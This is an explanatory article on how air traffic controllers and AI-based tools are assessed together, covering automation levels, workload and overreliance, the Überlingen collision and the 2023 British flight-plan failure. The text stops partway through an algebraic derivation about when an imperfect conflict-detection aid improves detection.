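# Assessing how air traffic controllers and AI tools work together

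## What controllers do and how their tools are assessed

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving. Licensed controllers watch the traffic at an airport or in a defined block of airspace and tell pilots when to climb, turn, slow down or hold short of the runway. Computers have helped them for decades, mostly by displaying traffic and predicting where it will go. Newer tools, many built with machine learning, also propose actions, and European planners expect later ones to carry out part of the work themselves. Assessing such a tool means finding out how well controllers and the tool perform together, which is harder to measure than how often the tool is right.

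The basic quantity is separation, the minimum distance controllers must keep between aircraft. En route, it is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) vertically, and either is enough. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation between two aircraft if nobody changes anything. Most conflicts never become actual losses of separation because a controller acts in time.

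### Tower, en-route and flow staff

Tower controllers handle aircraft on and around the airport. According to *The Tower Controller*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, they approve engine start, choose taxi routes and clear aircraft to take off and land, and they work mostly by looking out of the window. Much of their skill lies in deciding the order of departures and arrivals on the runway.

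En-route controllers, also known as area controllers, sit at radar displays in a control centre and look after flights in the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. SKYbrary's *The Area Controller* describes their work as a loop of scanning, planning and executing. They give each aircraft a second or two per scan and try not to leave any unattended for more than a minute. Two people normally run each sector of airspace. The planner controller looks ahead for problems and arranges with neighbouring sectors, mainly by telephone, how flights will enter and leave. The executive controller talks to the pilots.

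Traffic flow staff balance demand with capacity across a whole network, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*. In a ground delay program, they give flights arrival slots at a congested airport and hold them at their departure airports until it is time to leave. A ground stop keeps a whole category of flights on the ground, usually with little or no warning. The Points Guy reported from a visit to the FAA's national command center that nobody there talks directly to pilots. The same error rate in a tool has quite different consequences in flow management and en-route control, because a bad flow decision tends to cause delay or an overfull sector some time later, while a bad en-route instruction can cause a loss of separation within minutes.

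### One conflict, from detection to readback

SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* gives the example of a planner who receives advance notice of IVB995, an aircraft at flight level 320 (roughly 32,000 feet) whose pilot wants to climb to 400. Another aircraft, ABC123, is already cruising at 400 and will leave the sector over the same point, so the planner sets 380 as the exit level for IVB995. DJK0905 will also cross the route at 360, so the planner advises the executive to stop the climb at 340 for now.

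A few minutes later the crew of IVB995 call in, and the executive clears them to 340. The crew repeat the instruction as a safety check, and FAA procedures require the controller to listen to this readback and correct any errors. The executive then notices that IVB995 is climbing fast, agrees with the planner that 380 is feasible after all, asks the pilot whether the aircraft can keep up the rate, and clears the climb. Meanwhile, the planner phones the next sector to get a more direct route approved. IVB995 takes the direct route once it is above DJK0905, and is cleared to 400 when it is safely clear of ABC123.

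The first, cautious clearance to 340 illustrates a principle that NATS, the main British air traffic service, teaches its trainees. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), controllers should instruct aircraft so that separation would hold even if the controller never issued another instruction. If the radio had failed after that clearance, IVB995 would have levelled off 2,000 feet below the crossing traffic.

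Spotting a conflict can take some arithmetic. In an example from SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, one aircraft is 100 nautical miles from a crossing point and flying at 400 knots, so it will arrive in 15 minutes. A second aircraft is 20 miles farther from the crossing point but 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile every minute and will be 5 miles away when the first one crosses. The gap keeps shrinking after that because of the angle between the tracks, so the controller has to act. A strong wind can make such estimates wrong by changing which aircraft is faster over the ground.

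### What current tools do

Several tools do parts of this arithmetic. Medium-term conflict detection automatically compares predicted flight paths and displays a warning, usually in the aircraft's label. A what-if probe lets the controller test a clearance before giving it. Short-term conflict alert uses radar tracks to warn of an imminent loss of separation. It is a safety net and gives at most about two minutes' notice, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the body behind the European research programme for modernising air traffic management (SESAR). Its designers have to limit false alerts without suppressing real ones.

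The controller still makes most of the decisions. Carvell and colleagues write that tools in operation identify conflicts and predict paths without suggesting what to do, although SKYbrary describes a tactical tool in some systems that may suggest a turn for one or both aircraft. The controller normally chooses between a climb, a turn and a speed change, decides when to make it, agrees it with the neighbouring sector, speaks to the crew and checks that they comply. The tools also rely on the controller to enter route changes. If a busy controller does not do this when aircraft weave around thunderstorms, the predictions get worse just as the traffic becomes harder to follow.

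In July 2026, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij wrote in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that the only AI-based systems in operational use in control rooms and cockpits were aids that are not critical to safety, such as better weather prediction. The FAA's SMART tool came into use two months later.

### Levels of automation

A level of automation describes how much of the deciding and acting the machine does. European work uses two scales. SESAR's runs from 0 to 5, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI applications from 1A to 3B. The table aligns the two scales as Stroeve and colleagues do.

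| SESAR | EASA | Controller's authority | Who decides and acts | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Low automation | 1A | Full | The controller takes all decisions; the machine informs and may help carry them out | A detection tool marks two aircraft on converging paths |
| 1 Decision support | 1B | Full | The controller decides with the machine's help | A what-if probe tests a climb before the controller clears it |
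| 2 Resolution support | 2A | Full | The machine proposes a solution; the controller accepts or replaces it; the machine implements it under the controller's direction | The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for Alicante tower, proposes a runway order |
| 3 Conditional automation | 2B | **Partial: authority begins to pass to the machine here** | The machine selects and implements solutions; the controller supervises and can override | The automation guides aircraft that the controller has assigned to it |
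| 4 Confined automation | 3A | Limited | The machine decides and acts within a set scope; the controller steps in on request | A coordinator for drones and air taxis over a city |
| 5 Full automation | 3B | None | The machine decides and acts alone | Hypothetical: a drone corridor with no controller on duty |

The drone coordinator comes from HAIKU, a European research project, and is still a concept. It contained no actual AI, so the researchers used a "wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person plays the machine's part. EASA now also describes a level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions, but this is different from SESAR's level 0.

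Authority shifts between levels 2A and 2B. Up to 2A, nothing happens to an aircraft unless a controller wants it, whereas from 2B the tool acts unless a controller objects. The distinction is probably less clear in practice, because a controller who accepts proposal after proposal without time to examine them has full authority but may be exercising little of it. Another shift that matters for safety occurs between levels 3 and 4. At level 4 the controller no longer follows every decision, so the machine has to detect when a situation is outside its scope.

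SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A.3. Automation roadmap* puts European air traffic management at automation level 0 in 2030, level 2 in 2035, and level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045.

### Awareness, workload and reliance

Researchers usually split situation awareness into knowing what the traffic is doing (perception), what that means (comprehension) and what it will do next (projection). For the planner in the example, perception is reading that IVB995 is at level 320 and its crew wants 400, comprehension is seeing that the climb passes through DJK0905's level, and projection is judging where both aircraft will be when that happens. A tool that reports only the answer can leave the controller without comprehension and projection.

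Workload is the mental effort a task demands at a given moment. Too much of it slows reactions and causes errors. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* that automation can reduce workload by making a good proposal, or increase it by making an opaque one whose reasoning the controller has to reconstruct.

Overreliance means following or trusting a tool when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right. The same controller can do both with the same tool, and reducing one can increase the other. For example, if designers make a conflict alert more sensitive so that it misses fewer conflicts, it will also raise more false alarms. Controllers who have dismissed nine false alarms may then dismiss a tenth alert that is real.

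Skill fade, the loss of manual ability when a tool usually does the work, is the slowest of these effects. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. What remains is largely the rare, hard cases, plus the task of watching the machine. People are bad at watching for long when little happens. They also need to use a skill to keep it, and the automation has taken over the routine work that gave them practice. When something goes wrong and they have to take over, they therefore need more skill than before but have less of it. Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness whom Stroeve and colleagues cite, has added ironies specific to AI. One is that a more intelligent system is also more obscure, which makes it harder for people to tell where its limits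 are. SESAR's roadmap closely fits Bainbridge's description. Under the roadmap, people are expected to concentrate on situations too complex for the automation, and controllers are also expected to retain the appropriate skills. By Bainbridge's argument, concentrating on those situations makes the skills harder to retain unless somebody deliberately provides practice.

### Safety, resilience and the joint system

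Safety and resilience are different properties in air traffic control, though everyday speech equates them, and a system can have one without the other. Safety concerns the risk of harm in the operation, including when equipment fails. Resilience is the ability of the joint system (controllers, tools, procedures and traffic) to adjust before, during and after disturbances and keep working, including in conditions nobody expected. Researchers have tried to calculate resilience, using the British flight-plan failure of 2023 as one test case.

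Free routing shows how a change can improve safety while tools work but make the controllers' job harder when they fail. Aircraft traditionally follow fixed airways, and conflicts cluster where the airways cross. Experienced controllers know these hotspots and can often recognise a conflict from the positions of two aircraft alone. When airlines may plan direct routes instead, the number of conflicts generally falls, but according to SKYbrary the remaining ones are harder to identify because they can arise anywhere. Having fewer conflicts improves safety while the conflict detection tool is working. If the tool fails on a busy afternoon, controllers have to find the conflicts themselves, without familiar hotspots to check. This is an inference from how controllers work, and it doesn't require giving up free routing. But it means that a count of conflicts on normal days would record the gain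 in safety and miss the added difficulty when the tool fails.

For the same reason, we can infer little about the joint system from a good score for the AI component. Stroeve and colleagues state that the safety of an AI-based system depends on how the component interacts with other equipment, with people following procedures, and with conditions on the day, so it is not an intrinsic property of the system. Older methods of safety analysis, such as fault trees, were developed around physical parts that break, but an AI tool can contribute to an accident even when it works exactly as built.

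The share of conflicts that the tool and the controller both miss equals the share the tool misses multiplied by the share of those that the controller also misses. Suppose tool A misses 1 conflict in 100, and controllers, who keep scanning for themselves, catch 98 per cent of what it misses. The joint system then misses 1 conflict in 5,000. Suppose tool B misses only 1 in 200, but controllers have come to trust it and catch only half of its misses. The joint system then misses 1 in 400, more than twelve times as many as with tool A, even though tool B would do better on any test of the tool alone.

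Better tools may not have this effect, and a well-designed one may keep controllers scanning. But the second factor in the multiplication depends on how people use the tool, so tests on recorded traffic cannot measure it. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, that current AI is not inherently designed to optimise the whole system of people, machines and rules.

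### What assessors measure, and what they miss

To study that second factor, assessors mostly use human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real controllers handle simulated traffic with the tool. They can choose from different measures, none of which is enough alone.

Losses of separation are the most important outcome, but they are rare among competent controllers, so a trial of two designs may record none with either. Even then, controllers may have struggled to avoid them. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) warn in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* that controllers work harder as the task gets harder in order to maintain their performance.

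Response times, measured from when a conflict or advisory appears to when the controller acts, vary more and so distinguish designs better, but they are easy to misread. A controller may accept advice quickly because it was clear or because they didn't check it. A slow response may mean that the controller is confused, or that they have a plan and are waiting, like the executive controller who held back the direct route until IVB995 had climbed past DJK0905.

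The standard test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks about the traffic, such as which aircraft are climbing and which pair will come closest. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, calls the method the current gold standard but attaches many conditions. There should be no freeze in the first three minutes, at least two or three freezes per scenario at random moments, and about 10 to 15 questions per freeze, all within two minutes. Researchers often depart from these rules for practical reasons, which may make the results less valid. The method also tests what controllers can remember with the displays hidden, although at work they can look things up. Asking the questions while the task continues avoids the freeze but adds to the workload.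 Even a well-run test can't replace measuring performance, since *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

Workload ratings are easy to collect. Participants either give a number every few minutes or fill in a questionnaire afterwards, most often NASA's Task Load Index, which covers six aspects of effort and strain. The ratings rise with traffic, but they also depend on memory, and people differ a good deal in how they use a scale.

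Eye tracking can measure workload without asking people to report it. Navia and colleagues had 24 students with no air traffic control experience work six 16-minute radar scenarios, with 6 or 12 aircraft on screen at once. With more traffic, the students' pupils widened and they blinked less, and these two signals accounted for up to 94 per cent of the variation in workload. Pupil size would be hard to use as a workload measure where lighting varies, because the average pupil widened only from 3.41 to 3.44 millimetres in a windowless room under constant light, and ordinary changes in lighting move pupils far more than that.

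The busiest scenario included two built-in conflicts. In the simpler one, with two aircraft, participants who failed had mostly not looked at the pair for long enough. In the harder one, with three aircraft, those who failed had looked at length but done too little, whereas those who succeeded typically intervened at least twice. A long gaze can therefore mean that someone is handling the problem or is stuck on it. SKYbrary's view that resolving a conflict is relatively straightforward once a controller has identified it did not hold for these beginners, though it may well hold for professionals. How far the beginners' errors resemble those of licensed controllers is an open question.

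Researchers can estimate a controller's mental effort continuously, without interrupting the work, by recording brain signals with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). However, movement contaminates the recording, and fatigue or stress can change the signal just as workload can. Lower effort may mean that a tool has made the problem easier to understand, or that the controller has stopped thinking about it. Researchers can tell which only from a record of what the controller did next.

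None of these detects skill fade in an ordinary trial, because skills fade over months of working with a tool and a simulation campaign lasts days.

### Readiness levels

The amount of evidence to expect depends on how developed a design is. NASA's technology readiness levels (TRL) run from 1, where researchers have reported the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked successfully in operation. Engineers can advance a system partway up this scale without involving controllers. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society therefore drew up a parallel scale, human readiness levels (HRL), to rate how fit a technology is for its users. At HRL 5, users have tried prototypes in simulations of part of the task. HRL 6 requires a demonstration in a high-fidelity simulator or the real environment, and HRL 8 requires full testing and approval in operations with representative users.

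A tool's TRL and HRL should stay close together. If a conflict-resolution algorithm performs well on live traffic data but no controller has used it yet, its TRL may be 5 or 6 and its HRL 3. The gap means the team may have to redesign the display, the procedures or the algorithm late and at great expense. Approval by the authorities comes mainly at level 8, though Stroeve and colleagues want regulators involved much earlier. Level 9 on the human scale requires systematic monitoring of how people and the system perform together in service. This is the first stage at which skill fade, or a failure that occurs once in several years, has had time to appear, and by then the regulator has already approved the tool.

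## When tools fail: Überlingen in 2002 and the British flight-plan failure of 2023

Failures that happen once in several years rarely occur in a simulation campaign, so most of what we know about them comes from later investigations. Two such investigations are especially useful for assessing a new tool, although neither failure involved AI. In Zurich in 2002, a controller lost several tools at once while traffic continued as normal, and 71 people died. In Britain in 2023, a single flight plan stopped the computers that process flight plans. Managers sharply reduced traffic and nobody reported a safety incident, but the failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 people.

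### Zurich before the conflict

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels, near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for the airspace. The fullest reconstruction is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), which used flight recorders, radar data, radio recordings and four interviews with the controller. Its times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

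Technicians had planned about six hours of work that night to redraw the boundaries of the upper sectors. At 21:13 they switched the controller's workstation to "fallback mode", in which a simpler backup computer draws the radar picture. As a result, by 21:18 the system no longer attached callsigns from the flight plans to new radar targets, and the visual short-term conflict alert was off. The audible alert, which used a separate loudspeaker, still worked. The rules for fallback mode raised the minimum separation from 5 to 7 nautical miles.

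The controller could see some of this. The workstation marked unavailable radar modes in red, and he remembered the 7-mile rule. When the Boeing's callsign disappeared from the screen, he tried to reattach it by hand. But he could not tell from the screen that the conflict alert was off, because the screen looks the same when there is no conflict. The BFU found that he received no automatic notice of the loss. Its report is inconsistent about what he knew. The findings state that he was not aware of the loss, while the summary says he remembered it "only later on". The problem was hardly limited to him, since most of the Zurich controllers the investigators interviewed were not fully familiar with what fallback mode removed.

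Neither controller on the night shift had read the written notices about the work. The BFU thought this made little difference, since the notices did not explain which functions the controllers would lose.

At about 21:15 the second controller went to rest in a lounge beyond calling distance. Controllers at Zurich had done this on quiet nights for years, and management knew. One assistant stayed in the room, but she was not qualified to control traffic. Then the technicians asked to switch off the main telephone system. The remaining controller at first refused because he needed it, but agreed after the departing system manager assured him that it would be back in about 15 minutes and that a bypass system was available. The main lines went dead after 21:23. The bypass had a fault, which the controller discovered when he dialled.

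Two other people in the room could have helped him: a second system manager and a technical expert whom management had assigned as a link between controllers and technicians. Nobody had told the controller why they were there, and he assumed the expert was another technician.

### From 21:26 to 21:35

At 21:26:36 the controller cleared the Boeing to climb to flight level 360, which it reached at 21:29:50. Its crew did not have to report reaching that level. Twenty-one seconds later the Tupolev crew called in at the same level. The aircraft were still about 64 nautical miles apart, on tracks that crossed at right angles, and a routine instruction to descend 1,000 feet would have resolved the conflict. The paper strips that listed each flight's route showed no common crossing point, and both aircraft had since received more direct routes. The controller could find the conflict only by comparing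 the two aircraft's symbols and level readings on the radar.

He was busy with a third aircraft, a delayed Airbus A320 approaching the nearby regional airport of Friedrichshafen. Neither controller had known about it when the second one left. The Airbus was on a different radio frequency, which he handled from the next workstation, on a screen set to a different scale, so he moved between the two workstations on his chair. He also tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen over the faulty bypass.

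The visual alert would have appeared on the screens at both of the controller's workstations about two and a half minutes before the collision. At 21:33:24 the equivalent alert went off in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre. Controllers there tried eleven times to reach Zurich by phone, hearing first a busy signal and later a ringing tone. Nobody had told them about the maintenance, and calls to the dead lines did not transfer to the bypass.

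For a normal descent to preserve separation, the controller had to give the instruction by 21:33:49, but he gave it one minute late, at 21:34:49. The main telephone system had become available again at 21:34:37, and calls from Karlsruhe and Friedrichshafen began to arrive at 21:34:44. He answered none of them. He was dealing with the two aircraft by then, and the BFU also considers it very probable that he ignored the ringing because nobody had reported that the system was back in service.

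At 21:34:56, as the controller finished telling the Tupolev crew to descend, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on each aircraft issued a command. TCAS works independently of controllers. The units on two converging aircraft exchange data and coordinate their commands, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The Boeing's crew heard "descend" and complied, but the Tupolev's crew heard "climb" when they had already begun to descend. Although the copilot twice pointed out the command to climb, the Tupolev's captain chose to follow the controller, so both aircraft were now descending.

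The audible conflict alert sounded once in Zurich, at 21:35:00. It required no acknowledgement, and nobody heard it. At 21:35:03 the controller repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, when it was at their ten o'clock.

The controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the Boeing and the Tupolev were closing at about 710 knots, or 2.4 nautical miles between one picture and the next. At 21:35:12 the screen showed the Boeing 100 feet below its level, which was within tolerance. Its descent became clear only at 21:35:24, eight seconds before they collided. No data link carried TCAS commands to the ground, so he could learn of them only by radio. He missed the Boeing crew's report of a "TCAS descent" at 21:35:19, when both its pilots transmitted at once and the Airbus was calling on the other frequency. He had seen the Tupolev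 start to descend, believed he had solved the problem, and turned back to the Airbus.

### How much the missing warning mattered

According to the BFU, the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, showed that the TCAS commands would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The collision resulted from the combination of the two protections and from rules that were not clear enough about which one pilots should obey. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. An assessor who examined each protection separately could easily have approved both.

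The investigators identified the immediate causes of the accident as the controller's late detection of the conflict and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against TCAS. The systemic causes were the poor integration of TCAS into aviation's rules and the management of night staffing. The investigators did not blame the missing visual alert. They judged that fallback mode was good enough for safe operations, that air traffic control must be able to work without a conflict alert, and that one controller could in general have handled three aircraft.

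Each of these judgements is reasonable on its own, but the controller had to cope with all the losses at once, and nobody had assessed their combined effect. The centre's own risk managers did not know the work was taking place. In a study for Eurocontrol, *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), Johnson similarly criticised the investigation for offering few insights into the risk assessment that should come before such an upgrade, and noted that the recommendation on maintenance planning did not explicitly mention risk assessment.

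### One flight plan, two stopped systems

The British failure began with a fault in the data rather than in a controller's tools. Airlines file a plan for each flight through controlled airspace. Eurocontrol converts it to a standard format, adds waypoints along the route and forwards it to the countries concerned. In Britain, NATS operates a system called FPRSA-R, which extracts the part of the route inside UK airspace for the controllers' workstations.

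At 08:32 local time on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, FPRSA-R received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), an outside panel's report commissioned by the regulator, the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes what happened next. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and began looking for the exit. It correctly rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL was also in the original plan, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.

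The software had therefore produced a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup ran the same software, so when it took over and received the same plan, it disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds.

The main and backup systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms. This protected against hardware faults, which was the backup's main purpose, but not against an input that their shared software couldn't handle. NATS told the CAA panel that, because of the cost, it uses different software in main and backup systems only where safety depends on them most, such as radar and radio. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any service that uses different software for flight plans.

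Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only at about 60 an hour. FPRSA-R typically processes 700 to 800 an hour in a busy period and about 900 at peaks. Swanwick, the main English centre, had seven terminals for manual entry. The Scottish centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but its staff had only learned to make minor edits.

Controllers still had data at first because their system holds four hours of processed plans. The system keeps presenting these plans until they run out, but they become less accurate as aircraft change speed, route or level. Staff therefore used most of their manual capacity to correct the data for aircraft already in the air. NATS estimates that after about two hours the changes come too fast to enter by hand, even if stored data remains. NATS then has to restrict departures.

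| Local time | What happened | Limit on flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop and manual entry begins | None |
| 11:00 | First restrictions take effect | 360 |
| 12:30 | Restrictions tighten; stored data run out two minutes later | 60 |
| 13:00 | Restrictions tighten again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | Managers begin to ease the restrictions | Rising |
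| 18:03 | Restrictions end | None |

The lowest limit was half the nominal manual rate, probably because a flight needs more than one entry during a disruption, as airlines keep changing routes and departure times to get around the delays. The limits could not hold back aircraft already flying, or flights from airports outside Europe and its neighbouring regions.

### Why recovery took six hours

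The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, so every time engineers reconnected FPRSA-R, it received the plan again and stopped. The engineer with the right training was on call at home because of the holiday and, after remote repairs failed, needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart, which didn't help either. The team called the manufacturer only after more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

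NATS argued that the software was right to stop, since it could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The CAA panel disagreed and held that the design should have set the faulty plan aside. Tests by NATS in June 2024 support the panel's view, showing that the original 2018 version of the software would have sent this plan for manual handling and continued with the rest. The manufacturer largely rewrote the software in 2021 to introduce free routing in Prestwick's upper airspace, and the new version lacked the check that would have caught the problem. NATS had not known that the check existed. The regulator did not audit the change, which it considered unlikely to introduce significant safety risks. The events of 2023 suggest it was right about safety, but reviewers considering only safety would have had no reason to check whether the software had become less resilient.

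Hiring more people to enter flight plans by hand would have been expensive. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could reach 80 per cent of the automatic rate, and that employing them for the seven busiest months would cost £10.75 million a year. The failure cost airlines, passengers and others an estimated £75 million to £100 million, so even if the extra staff had prevented all the harm, they would have paid for themselves only if such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years or so. NATS also expected more typing errors, which it considered an unacceptable safety risk. The panel accepted both arguments but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would keep more airspace open for longer.

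### Measuring the loss

*Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control* (Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes resilience from robustness, which is resistance to known or expected errors. By this distinction, the British backup was robust against hardware faults. Any resilience came from people, who reduced the traffic, picked out individual flights that could still depart safely and eventually found the faulty plan.

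To turn resilience into a number, engineers can plot performance against time. The curve runs level at the normal rate, drops when the disturbance hits, reaches its lowest point and climbs back. Its features are the speed of the drop, its depth and the time to recovery. The area between the normal line and the actual curve gives the total loss:

loss = ∫ (normal rate − actual rate) dt

If performance drops at once and then recovers evenly, the area is a triangle, so the loss is half the depth multiplied by the recovery time. For example, two hypothetical units each normally handle 40 flights an hour. Unit A falls to 20 and recovers over one hour, and unit B falls to 30 and recovers over two.

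| Time after the failure | Unit A, flights per hour | Unit B, flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 20 | 30 |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 32.5 |
| 60 minutes | 40 | 35 |
| 120 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| **Flights lost** | **½ × 20 × 1 = 10** | **½ × 10 × 2 = 10** |

Both units lose 10 flights, but they face different risks. Suppose that aircraft already in the air reach each unit at 30 an hour for the first half hour, and nobody can hold them on the ground. Unit B can handle all 15. Unit A averages 25 an hour over that period, so it can handle only 12.5, and its controllers can't give two or three aircraft the attention they need. Unit B runs below strength for twice as long, which leaves more time for a second fault to occur and for delays to spread. An assessor would need at least the depth and the recovery time, as well as the total, to tell these situations apart.

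The result also depends on which measure the assessor plots. In Britain, the rate of automatic processing collapsed at 08:32 and recovered at 14:27, while flight restrictions lasted from 11:00 to 18:03. Disruption to passengers lasted longer, and some did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. A plot of reported safety incidents would have been flat throughout.

In Zurich, a curve of flights handled would have stayed level until the collision, since nobody reduced the traffic when the tools became unavailable. But the safety margin shrank. One measure of that margin is the time between noticing a conflict and the last moment for a normal instruction, and the controller acted a minute after that moment had passed. Measuring resilience therefore requires at least two curves, one for traffic and one for margin, because a unit can maintain one by letting the other fall.

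### The FARO project

FARO, a research project under the SESAR programme, tried to estimate such effects before a change goes into service. *AI assesses the safety and resilience impacts of changes to ATM systems*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research results service, describes FARO's method, which combines expert knowledge with operational data. Experts and analysts identify factors that matter for safety and resilience, such as workload, weather and the number of delayed aircraft. They link these in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on the factors pointing to it.

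Such a network can represent failures that share a cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a centre's visual alert is off on 1 night in 100 and its telephones are off on 1 night in 100. If the outages were independent, both would be off on 1 night in 10,000. If technicians also disconnect the phones on half of the nights when the alert is off for maintenance, both are off on about 1 night in 200, which is fifty times as often. The failures at Zurich shared a cause in this way, as did those of the two British systems, which both stopped over the same flight plan. The network gives the higher figure only if the person building it includes an arrow for the connection.

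FARO's researchers also used language-processing software on the free text of Spanish and British safety reports to find contributing factors that often get overlooked, such as excessive workload. They tested the approach on three changes in Spain: direct routing around Santiago, new sector boundaries above Barcelona for traffic to the Balearic Islands, and a system that sends data from aircraft directly to Barcelona's approach controllers. With data going back to 2013, they could compare the periods before and after each change.

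The project's coordinator, Christian Eduardo Verdonk Gallego, told CORDIS that the model accurately predicted safety levels in every case and captured, for the first time, how controllers changed their strategies as traffic changed. The change above Barcelona reduced the number of conflicts controllers had to solve and increased capacity while maintaining safety. This is encouraging, but it is the project's own assessment and comes without error rates. Comparing results over several years also requires separating the effect of the change from everything else that altered, including traffic.

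A larger limit here is that all three cases were planned changes, not sudden failures. A model that learns from past operations has little data on a combination of circumstances that has never occurred. FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans before one stopped it. Safety reports also have gaps, because they cover only what people notice and are willing to report. The BFU found that some Zurich controllers distrusted the internal reporting scheme because they suspected that management might use it to punish them. FARO's approach looks more useful for comparing two airspace designs than for finding the next problem like DVL.

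### What a design needs

The Zurich controller could see that his system was in fallback mode, but he had to remember which functions were missing. A display should name them. Controllers would soon stop noticing a long list of indicators, so designers have to choose which functions get one. A function needs its own indicator when its absence looks the same as having nothing to report. In Zurich, a missing callsign was obvious, but a missing alert looked the same as having no conflict. Most tools that offer advisories have this problem, since an empty panel can mean that the traffic needs no action or that the tool has stopped. (A tool that keeps running and gives wrong answers is even harder to notice.) The BFU recommended an indication at the workstation whenever the conflict alert is unavailable, and an audible alert that continues until the controller acknowledges it. The unanswered telephone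 is a reason to add a clear signal when a function comes back.

Controllers need to be able to handle the traffic that managers admit even if a tool fails. Suppose controllers can handle 40 flights an hour in a sector without a new tool and 50 with it, and managers fill the sector to 50. If the tool fails and restrictions take half an hour to reduce traffic, five more flights will arrive than controllers can handle. In Britain the first restrictions took effect almost two and a half hours after the failure, and the delay was tolerable because the system had stored four hours of flight plans. A tool that resolves conflicts minutes ahead has no comparable reserve. Managers can keep traffic near the level controllers can handle unaided, buy a second tool that doesn't share the first one's software, or find a way to reduce traffic within minutes. They also need to remeasure unaided capacity every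 year or so, because it will fall as controllers' skills fade.

Staffing should be assessed too. After the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times, and either add another for the Friedrichshafen approach or transfer that work to a different unit.

People also have to practise going back to manual work, which is harder after a sudden failure than in a planned handover of tasks. Zurich's controllers did not train regularly in fallback mode, and their refresher courses included no comprehensive simulator training for emergencies. In Britain, the telephone conference that NATS used to brief airlines and airports could not handle the demand, and the CAA panel thought that realistic testing would have exposed this problem. It recommended regular rehearsals across the industry. An inquiry into the NATS failure of December 2014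 had already found a significant lack of planning for major incidents.

A useful rehearsal would combine losses, as both of these failures did. It could take away the conflict alert and the telephones together, add an unexpected arrival, and use the staff who would be there at night or on a public holiday, including the engineer who is an hour and a half away. Assessors could record how long the controller takes to notice each loss, how much margin remains then, and how quickly someone reduces the traffic or calls for help.

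## Experiments with conflict-detection aids that sometimes fail

In Zurich the visual conflict alert was off. An aid can also be wrong while it is on, either by missing a conflict or by raising a false alarm about two aircraft that would have passed safely. Researchers study these errors by deliberately building them into an aid that people use in experiments. They use missed conflicts to test whether controllers still search the traffic themselves and false alarms to test whether controllers still act on alerts.

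### Conflicts the aid misses

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The experiments simulated Free Flight, a proposal for pilots and controllers to share decisions. In the first experiment, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when they used a reliable conflict-detection aid. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

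The most likely explanation is that controllers search less carefully when an aid is searching too. But we can't tell from this result whether the inaccurate aid did more harm than good, because an aid that makes controllers worse at finding the conflicts it misses may still help them with many others.

### When an imperfect aid helps

Some algebra shows where the balance lies. Let r be the share of conflicts the aid catches, m the share a controller catches without any aid, and f the share the controller catches of those the aid misses. Suppose also that controllers resolve every conflict the aid flags. The joint system then catches r through the aid, and the controller adds a share f of the remaining 1 − r. The aid improves detection if

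r + (1 − r)f > m

which rearranges to

r > (m − f) / (1 − f)

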